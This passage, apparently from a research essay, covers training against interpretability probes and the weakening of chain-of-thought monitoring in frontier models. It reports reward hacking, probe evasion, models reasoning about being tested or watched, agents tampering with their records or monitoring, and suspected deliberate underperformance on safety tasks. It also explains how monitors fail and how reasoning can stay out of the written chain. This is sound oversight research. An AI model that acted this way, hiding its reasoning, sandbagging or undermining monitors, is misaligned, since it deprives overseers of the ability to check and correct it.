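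$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[u]$$

where $u$ is how much more the features appear in the preferred response than in the rejected one. The first average is over examples in the group and the second is over all the others. Suppose that $u$ for refusals averages −0.20 on requests for dangerous information and +0.05 elsewhere. Then $\Delta$ is −0.25, and one would expect training to weaken refusals on dangerous requests in particular.

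Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its responses before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much clusters of response features changed. For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%, partly because many of these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison used prompts from Dolci itself, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations.

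The most worrying prediction was that training on Dolci would lead the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less robust on standard safety tests. Other examples trained it to flatter people who proposed speculative physics and to add links on sensitive topics. Nearly all of those links were invented.

With such a list, a developer can delete the offending examples or only the offending tokens. Training then puts very little pressure on the features being read, because the readings come from fixed text and the model gets no reward for changing them. But filtering works only if the filter finds the behaviour. The team removed examples of fan fiction on questionable themes, and the model still became somewhat more inclined to write it. The data from the earlier fine-tuning stage contained a much larger cluster of such examples, so the model probably already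 knew how to write this kind of fiction, and related examples in the preference data may have been enough to make it do so more often.

### Steering during training

Developers can also change a model's activations during training. Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others introduced persona vectors for this in 2025. A persona vector for flattery is the model's average activations over flattering responses minus its average over neutral ones. Adding the vector to the activations as the model writes makes the model flatter more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

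The less obvious use is to add the flattery vector during training so that the final model flatters less. If the training data contain a lot of flattery, the vector already makes the flattering words probable, so gradient descent changes the weights little to produce them. The developer removes the vector after training, and the model has still learned whatever else was in the data.

Inoculation prompting can achieve the same effect with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training, so that the model learns to show it on request rather than all the time. This is probably also why, in the GPT-4o-mini experiment with perfect labels, the model hacked less when the training examples kept the instruction about passing the tests than when it was deleted.

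Bhalla and colleagues treat steering, inoculation prompting and filtering as ways of "explaining away" a trait, and add a fourth, which changes the reward directly:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here $s$ is the score that a probe or feature gives the trait in a response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In an ideal training run with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. If the data effectively add 0.5 to the reward for bold text and $\beta$ is 0.5, bold responses become $e^{0.5/0.5}$, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to plain ones. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward of the bold responses removes the whole effect.

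The team first tested all four methods on traits it had planted, such as a habit of bringing up goblins. It added each trait to the examples for 5% of the prompts. All the methods could reduce the traits, but deleting tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits, such as avoiding conflict, that aren't tied to particular words.

Formatting was a harder test because different kinds tend to occur together. When the team tried to reduce only bold text, or only tables, the other kinds usually declined too. A linear probe for one kind of formatting had evidently learned to detect fancy formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but reduced the formatting less. A probe may therefore respond to something broader than the labeled property it is named after.

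The team trained four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to restore the refusals that Dolci had weakened. Only the change to the reward increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

The team steered the models with a refusal vector while training them on the preferred responses, many of which complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, the same vector had less effect on the trained models. A vector recalculated from a trained model was also weaker than it should have been, though not by as much. Training had apparently counteracted the steering by changing how the model represented refusal. Steering on the rejected responses instead, so that the vector accounted for the refusals being penalized, worked better and left a more usable vector.

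Behaviours tied to particular prompts were the hardest to change. The best method for each of four such behaviours reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links, so being able to predict that data will teach a behaviour is evidently not enough to prevent it. The other three, including the flattery about physics, may be too closely connected to how the model behaves in general.

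### Rewards from a frozen copy

A developer can go further and let probes grade what the model writes during reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false claims stated as fact, in Google's Gemma-3-12B.

Checking long factual answers takes a lot of work. The team used about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, searched the web and labelled each claim as supported or not. It also graded Gemma's attempts to fix its mistakes. The team fitted four probes to imitate these labels using activations from the original, frozen Gemma.

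One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If the second probe's score is high enough, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. The remaining two probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by two text-based grades, also from the original Gemma, for whether the response is readable and on topic. Without those grades, a model might earn reward for text that scores well on the probe but is useless to readers.

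After 360 steps of training, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. To get this result, it made 32 attempts at each intervention and used the probes to help choose the best one.

| Where the reduction came from | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Interventions inserted into an answer affected what the model wrote next | 35 |
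| The interventions resolved false claims | 13 |

So most of the improvement depended on running the probes and inserting interventions whenever the model was in use. Training had made the model itself only slightly less prone to hallucinate. Gemma without the extra training reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own interventions.

The 10-point improvement seems real. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not reduce false claims by claiming less. Scores on standard benchmarks were similar, and Gemini picked the trained model's answers over the original's 50.9% of the time. The evaluation used the same grading methods as the training labels, so consistent errors by Gemini would be hard to notice, although Prasad and colleagues also audited labels by hand.

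The probes' greatest advantage was their low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 with the probes, while Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written scores at identifying good interventions. Selecting from 256 attempts with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting with the written scores. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about which interventions were good that its written scores did not reflect.

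Because the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the model, the trained model can't earn reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that produces misleading probe readings, but this doesn't seem to have happened much here. In a check on one training run, the reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation could change this.

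Because the probe runs on a frozen copy, its reward can depend only on the submitted text, like that of any other reward model. If one network works out the leap-year repair and another has memorized it, but both submit the same text, they get the same reward. The method uses the activations of a model that isn't being trained to grade the output of one that is. That can be very valuable when grading is expensive, but it doesn't give training access to the trained model's reasons.

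### Rewards from the model's own activations

To get that access, the developer has to apply the probe to the model that is learning. Write $q_\theta(y)$ for the probe's reading when a model with weights $\theta$ processes a rollout $y$. By the product rule, the gradient of the average reading has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[q_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[q_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, q_\theta(y)\big]$$

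The first part is the ordinary policy gradient with the probe's reading as the score, and it changes which rollouts the model generates. The second part changes how the model represents a rollout it has already generated. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the second part is zero because the reading doesn't depend on $\theta$.

If a developer adds the probe's reading to the score, reinforcement learning follows only the first part. The activations may still shift, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. If the developer instead differentiates through the probe, as with any other loss, training also follows the second part. Training can then lower the reading for hard-coded programs while the model keeps writing the same programs.

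A falling reading is therefore ambiguous, so an experiment has to measure the behaviour separately. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models towards safer and more honest behaviour using probes on their own activations, then checks whether the behaviour improves and whether the unwanted property is still detectable. It compares single probes with groups of probes, linear probes with non-linear ones, and fixed probes with ones updated as the model changes.

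Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found that the result depends on the settings. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was small, reward hacking and evasion of the probe were common. Honest behaviour appeared when that penalty and the penalty from the probe were both high enough. Training against a probe on the model's own activations can therefore work, at least in a small experiment, but a developer can't assume it has worked just because the probe's reading is low.

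Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found a simpler way that a low reading can be misleading. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems, rewarding it for passing one test that it could see. They kept other tests hidden and counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

Before training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to recorded rollouts from an earlier run and tested it on 256 of them, half of which were hacks. Its AUROC was 0.775, which met the standard they had set. They then trained three models with the probe's reading as a penalty, applied both in the reward and through the probe itself. The reading stayed at about one billionth from the first recorded step to the last. By the end of training, between 95.3% and 96.9% of the three models' programs were hacks, compared with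 98.4% for a model trained with no monitor.

The probe's reading was already near zero before training could have had much effect, so the models hadn't learned to evade it. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the program. During training, however, their code appended a short fixed exchange to every rollout and applied the probe after it. At that position the reading was practically the same near-zero value whatever the model had done, so the penalty was about a billionth of a point. Differentiating through the probe didn't help either, because at a probability of $q$ the slope of the probability curve is $q(1-q)$, which is also about a billionth.

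As Zhou and Tao say, the experiment doesn't test whether a working probe would have prevented the hacking. It does give a strong reason to test a probe in the exact position and format that will be used in training. Doing so on a few known hacks would have exposed the fault before training began. The hidden tests exposed it afterwards, but a developer who looked only at the monitor would have seen apparently perfect results.

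The problem also affected monitors other than the probes that were read in the wrong place. Two of these estimated how early in its reasoning a model had settled on its answer. In all six runs trained against them, the final median reading was zero, while the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%.

### Whether tests on artificial models carry over

If a developer trains on one interpretability tool, another could serve as the held-out check. Researchers first have to establish that the other tool works, usually by testing it on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. If the tool finds the quirk, that is some evidence that it works.

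Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much such results depend on how the quirk was trained into the model. They used seven training methods to make 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of one another.

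They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the responses of a model that has the quirk or, in some cases, has been told to act as if it did. They then applied several interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

An investigator who used the activation oracle and didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The rate fell to 5.6% when the model being copied had learned its quirk through DPO. It was 10.8% when the team instead worked the quirk into the developers' original preference data, so that the model learned it in the normal course of training. This last method is probably closer to how an unwanted trait would arise in practice, and the usual test models may be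 unrealistically easy. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the artificial style of the usual training data leaves traces that the tools detect.

Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had hoped would make the tests more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two and little different in four. Changing the order of the training data hardly mattered, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the results.

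These models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. But the result is relevant to how far behaviour determines a model's internals. The models in each family behaved almost alike on the relevant prompts, yet how easily a tool could find the cause varied severalfold. A tool that works on a model organism may therefore fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour some other way. The best results came from comparing a model's activations with those of the model it was trained from. Developers have earlier versions of their own models, but a full training run changes a model in many ways besides the one an auditor is looking for.

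### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to train the model from the start so that some of its internal variables have known meanings. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, this way. They used language models to label more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, then placed a layer of these concepts between the main body of the network and its output.

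In simplified form, the score for a possible output token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \sum_c a_c\, (v_c \cdot W_y) + u \cdot W_y$$

where $a_c$ is how active concept $c$ is, $v_c$ is the concept's direction, $W_y$ is the output layer's weights for the token, and $u$ is everything the named concepts don't cover. Since the score is a sum, one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to it. One can also turn a concept up or down and know that the model really does use it, which an ordinary probe can't guarantee.

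Adding the concepts reduced performance modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the reduction stayed small and roughly constant. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the part without names.

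The sum is exact, but it explains only the last stage of the computation, not how the main body of the network calculates how active each concept is. A motive missing from the 33,000 concepts could still operate through the unnamed part, $u$. If a developer penalised the concept of cheating during reinforcement learning, the model might cheat less, or it might come to represent cheating in $u$. As with a probe, the developer would need a separate check to tell which had happened.

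### Should interpretability enter training at all?

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers should use interpretability to guide training. The company compares ordinary training to selective breeding and training guided by interpretability to genetic engineering. It wants developers to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and choose which lessons to keep.

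Goodfire gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in pirate speech. Training on many such texts teaches a model both arithmetic and pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder can split the change to the model into parts, some of which concern pirates. Deleting those parts fails because the training data still contain pirate words, and the model learns another way to produce them. Goodfire is therefore looking for methods that don't work against gradient descent, and reports that some have worked in its experiments.

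Critics call this "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the standard warning that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. The post acknowledges that choosing among the parts of a gradient is different from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough. One commenter thought that there are good and terrible ways to connect interpretability to a reward, and that the theory to tell them apart doesn't exist yet.

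Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but does not claim that developers should use them on their most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and that there is no obvious reason to allow behaviour as a stand-in but forbid activations. He adds that some aims may be much easier to specify with activations, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons rather than only because it knows it is being watched.

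He also expects some methods to be much safer than others. An intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by defeating it. If the model can also do well by learning the intended behaviour, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than the behaviour is to learn. This fits the results on refusals, where steering against what the data taught worked badly and steering that accounted for it worked better.

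The best reply in the comments is that training on activations removes a developer's last independent check. If training on behaviour makes a model look good, the developer can still read its chain of thought, and if that has been trained too, they can look at its activations. If the activations are then used in training and the bad signs disappear, one obvious possibility is that the model now represents the same thing differently, and the developer has nothing else to inspect. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect a problem.

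Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools, which may not all fail at once. A non-linear probe may work where a linear one has failed, and an activation oracle may work where both have. Goodfire similarly proposes using tools that need little compute in training and keeping slower, more powerful ones for testing. It says, though, that all such solutions are still hypothetical and that most current tools share assumptions about how networks represent things. The tools might therefore fail together. The model organism results make Goodfire's proposal harder to rely on. An activation oracle, one of the tools Goodfire would reserve for testing, missed most of the quirks in the more realistic models before anyone had trained against it.

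Nanda also defends his position by saying that, in February 2026, he knew of no lie detector he trusted, so critics were protecting a check that developers could not yet depend on. This reduces the immediate harm that experiments could do, but one could equally conclude that developers should find out which checks work before training on any.

Even Nanda is wary of refitting a probe regularly as the model changes, for example every 100 steps. If the probe is fixed, the model may move away from the direction it measures, but a developer can probably fit a new probe afterwards. Regular refitting would probably make the method more effective at first, because each new probe could detect the property again after the model changed. But it also rewards the model for being hard to probe by any means, and after enough training the developer might be unable to fit a probe that works. A commenter objected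 that if a new linear probe can detect the property after the model's first change, linear probes will probably keep working after later changes. Experiments could settle this by comparing fixed and refitted probes, then trying to detect the property with new tools.

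## What measurements of frontier models show about access to their reasoning

The dispute over training on activations matters more if the chain of thought is becoming less informative. For several years developers could read much of their models' reasoning, mostly as a side effect of how the networks compute. Measurements from 2026 suggest that this access is weakening in the newest models.

### Why models write down hard reasoning

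Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and for earlier ones. A result from a high layer can reach a lower layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. Before writing anything, the model can do at most 100 steps that each depend on the one before. If a problem needs 1,000 such steps, the model has to write something down along the way. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is about $L \times T$, so this problem needs at least ten tokens. In practice it would probably need many more, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry only about 17 bits back to the first layer.

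Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory that transformers must use for sufficiently hard tasks. People can usually read it because pretraining on human text gives models a strong habit of using words in their ordinary senses. Models also write down a lot of reasoning that they could do internally. When they exploited flaws in their rewards, for example, they often wrote things like "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues didn't know how much of the reasoning models wrote down because they needed to and how much out of habit.

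The difference matters because a habit can change even when the task doesn't. Deciding to return 366 in the leap-year task takes very little reasoning, so a model doesn't need to mention it. A plan to sabotage a company's research unnoticed for weeks would probably take more working memory. Even then, the model might write out only the innocent part of its reasoning if the incriminating part is short enough to fit in the activations.

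Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote the paper and called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. If developers greatly increase outcome-based training, chains of thought could drift away from readable English, because the score doesn't depend on readability. Training on the chain of thought, or on answers that the same weights produce, could change what the chain reveals. New architectures could remove the need for models to write out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues worry even about developers who read the chains only to find and fix training tasks that models can exploit, because over many training runs this could put something like evolutionary pressure on the chains.

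They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. But they accepted that supervising the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

### Readable chains of thought in 2025

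The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so researchers often measure simpler properties of the text the model produces.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored the legibility and coverage of chains of thought from 0 to 4. Legibility is how easily the person who wrote the prompt could follow the chain. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the chain. A chain in clear English that skips the hardest step is legible but has poor coverage, while a complete proof in a language the user can't read has full coverage and a legibility of 0.

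Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, did the scoring. To check the scoring, the team damaged some good chains of thought by replacing words with nonsense or removing paragraphs, and the appropriate score fell each time. They then scored five models on difficult questions, mostly in science and mathematics, and converted the average scores to percentages.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
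| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are high, although Qwen3's 95.3% for coverage could mean that nearly one chain in five lost a point. DeepSeek-R1 still switched to Chinese occasionally, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave an answer that neither appeared in its reasoning nor was supported by it.

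Emmons and colleagues used hard questions because a model may already know the answer to an easy one and write a justification afterwards. They also scored only correct answers, so that a model's confusion wouldn't lower its readability score. Full coverage means a reader could reach the answer from the text, but not that the model reached it that way. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores don't measure faithfulness, and that developers would need other tests for models that try to avoid detection.

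A more direct approach is to measure how well a monitor separates good behaviour from bad. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which describes tests that OpenAI introduced in December 2025, multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless ones that it does not flag, much as Yan and Hewitt did. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores 0. OpenAI found that monitors could do far better with the chain of thought than with only actions and outputs. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer, as one would expect if long reasoning leaves more of the necessary steps in the text.

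### Control over the chain of thought

A model could keep a thought out of its chain of thought if it didn't need to write the thought down, or if it could control what the chain contains. Researchers therefore measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, usually called its no-CoT ability. They also measure controllability, which is how well the model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. A model that has these abilities may still reason openly.

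In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that all 13 models it tested rarely followed instructions about how to write their reasoning. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined a question from an existing benchmark with such an instruction, for example to write only in lowercase letters or to add a certain word to every sentence. The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

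Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control declined when models reasoned for longer. One seven-billion-parameter model lost over 90% of its control score during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI didn't know why control was so poor or whether it would stay that way, so it decided to publish the scores for new models as an early warning.

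These tests measure how well a model follows a user's instruction. A model that hid a bad aim would be doing so without being instructed to, and it might need to leave out only one revealing sentence. That could be easier than keeping thousands of words in lowercase, so a low score is reassuring but doesn't rule out concealment.

### GPT-6 Astra and fewer flags

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, monitors failed to detect it doing badly on purpose and missed some attempts at sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks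 that need little reasoning.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI did report this change, but *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, argued that the company seemed to be playing down the loss of monitorability.

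In the same overview, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol. One piece of evidence was that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate $m$ and that monitors detect a share $d$ of it. The rate of correct flags is then

$$f = m \times d$$

If Sol misbehaves in 2% of tasks and monitors catch 80% of these cases, they correctly flag 1.6% of tasks. For Astra, they would correctly flag 0.8% if it misbehaved half as often and was equally easy to catch, or if it misbehaved as often as Sol and they caught only 40% of cases. Astra also did better on other tests, so it may well be better behaved. But to the extent that the flags depended on the chain of thought, we can't tell from the number of flags which explanation is right, because the detection rate $d$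 has probably changed too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's detailed safety document, has a similar difficulty measuring reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored. OpenAI revised the document after a few days to emphasise that it counts such reasoning only when it appears in the chain of thought. If a future model has a lower count, it may be thinking less about its graders or only writing less about them. The revision also warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

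### Better prediction and less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) traced some of the change to specific stages of development. Base models with lower perplexity and models with certain architectural changes had greater no-CoT ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

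Perplexity measures how uncertain a base model is about the next token in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining lowers perplexity because the loss it minimizes is the logarithm of perplexity. If lower perplexity makes written reasoning less necessary, then ordinary progress in pretraining also reduces an overseer's access to the model's reasoning.

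A likely reason is that people often write down results without showing their working. A textbook may give the answer immediately after the question, and a model can predict that answer well only if it remembers it or can calculate it without writing out the steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered evidence from several sources that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning without writing, and called on all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. This correlation doesn't isolate the cause, because a bigger network usually has lower perplexity but may also have more layers, which would let it do more steps before it writes anything.

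Whether reinforcement learning increases or reduces a model's control probably depends on the model, the tasks and the data. The March finding was that training on mathematics greatly reduced a small model's control, while OpenAI found in November that reinforcement learning can increase it. The effect of model-generated data may be easier to explain. If the data include chains of thought from earlier models, a new model learns to write them like any other text, and may become just as able to adjust them on request.

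OpenAI calls no-CoT ability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. It still concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

### The UK institute's tests

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI was likely to change. It warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. AISI then tracked properties relevant to oversight in models it tested before release. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

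The increase in no-CoT ability was especially large. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI gave models mathematics problems and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

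These times estimate how difficult the problems are for people. A student might spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recalls at once, so the result doesn't mean that Astra does 40 minutes of human thinking in its activations. It also doesn't establish how long a plan to sabotage a project could be before the model needed to write it down. But a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier, because the model could have done more kinds of reasoning without writing them there.

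Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网. This was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do anything similar without instructions.

Some models also reason about whether anyone is testing or watching them. In 96% of its attempts at one evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. This comparison is more informative than most because the same model can be tested with and without the notice.

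Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, so the decline isn't confined to OpenAI. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own records or weaken the company's monitoring, but their reasoning remained transparent when they did. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which accompanied the technical findings, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. Developers may be able to reverse some of it, since Anwar and colleagues improved monitorability with further training, though in smaller models.

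### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some architectures let a model do more steps before it writes anything. A looped transformer, for example, passes activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. If a 100-layer network repeats its whole stack ten times for each token, it can perform up to 1,000 dependent steps before the first word. With $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and $R$ repetitions, the maximum number of steps rises from $L \times T$ to about $L \times R \times T$, so a developer can increase $R$ instead of letting the model write more.

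Extra passes are useful only if the network can keep its intermediate results intact. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found that looped networks often overwrite correct deductions and can undo a finished solution. Liu added a connection that learns which past results to keep and how much of each update to accept. A network with seven million parameters then solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles, and it continued to improve beyond 20,000 effective steps. It solved only 13.6% of ARC-AGI-2, a more varied set of visual puzzles, with two attempts at each. An ordinary transformer would need written notes to work through a sudoku, but a network trained on puzzles is very different from a general language model.

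Another approach keeps the chain of thought but replaces its words with continuous "thoughts", which are lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself. A token can carry about 17 bits, whereas a list of several thousand numbers can carry far more and needn't correspond to any word. Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, trained models to use such thoughts by starting with easy problems and gradually making them harder. With feedback on answers alone, the models learned multi-digit addition and two other simple tasks, and they did at least as well as models also given feedback on their intermediate steps.

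Reasoning in continuous thoughts would take a developer closer to the position of natural selection. A developer who trains only on outcomes can still read an ordinary chain of thought afterwards, or decide later to grade its steps. Continuous thoughts leave no written steps to read or grade, and outcome-only training works without them. The developer could still examine the activations. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company already uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. However, a probe detects only the properties it was trained to detect. Korbak and colleagues also suggested hybrid designs that would do some of the reasoning in activations and the rest in text.

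The press has reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and some commentators concluded that it writes less of its reasoning for this reason. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questioned whether the two are related. According to Sify's summary, Raschka argued that looping is an old technique and that there was no public confirmation that it accounts for Astra's lower monitorability. The November study did find that some architectural changes increase no-CoT ability in general. However, Astra's no-CoT ability could also come from lower perplexity, and its terser reasoning from something in later training.

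### Deliberately poor work

Deliberately poor work is difficult for any monitor to catch, because the model may take no forbidden action and the result looks like an honest failure. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging its own work on safety tasks it disliked.

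Deliberate failure could also distort tests of monitorability. Transformer reported researchers' warning that misaligned models might mislead their developers in such tests. For example, a model that deliberately broke the instruction to write in lowercase would seem to have less control over its chain of thought than it had.

A developer can test for the behaviour Williams worries about with matched coding tasks, presenting similar work either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Suppose a model completes 20% of the tasks with the safety framing and 30% with the other. If the tasks weren't matched, the safety research might simply be harder, but with similar work in both groups, the framing is the most likely cause of the difference. If a second model showed no gap on the same tasks, the developer would also know that the safety framing doesn't make every model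 do worse.

Such a test uses only outcomes, but it could detect something that a monitor misses, because the researchers choose which outcomes to compare. By a standard calculation, they would need about 290 independent items in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between rates of 20% and 30%. A single failed task couldn't provide this evidence, and researchers can't tell from the totals which failures were deliberate.

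The scores alone wouldn't explain the gap either, even if it grew during reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards may have favoured holding back on work the model objected to, or an existing reluctance may have become easier to measure as the model improved. For example, if the model had completed 10% of the safety items and 15% of the others early in training, and 20% and 30% later, the gap would have doubled from five points to ten, although the safety score would have stayed at two thirds of the other. Reinforcement learning might also have made the model better at recognising what a task was for.

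Comparing a model with its predecessor can't settle such questions, because the two differ in too many ways. The fall in monitorability from Sol to Astra therefore can't be attributed to a particular change in development. Yan and Hewitt could attribute their models' behaviour to the reward because they trained copies of the same model on the same prompts and changed only the reward. A developer could run a similar test on a frontier model by training several copies of one saved version with different rewards or data, then giving each copy the matched tasks and the tests of monitorability. Testing the effect of looping would require pretraining models with different architectures from the start. Even one such comparison would be very expensive at the scale of a frontier model, although OpenAI did repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to investigate the accidental grading of its chain of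 thought.
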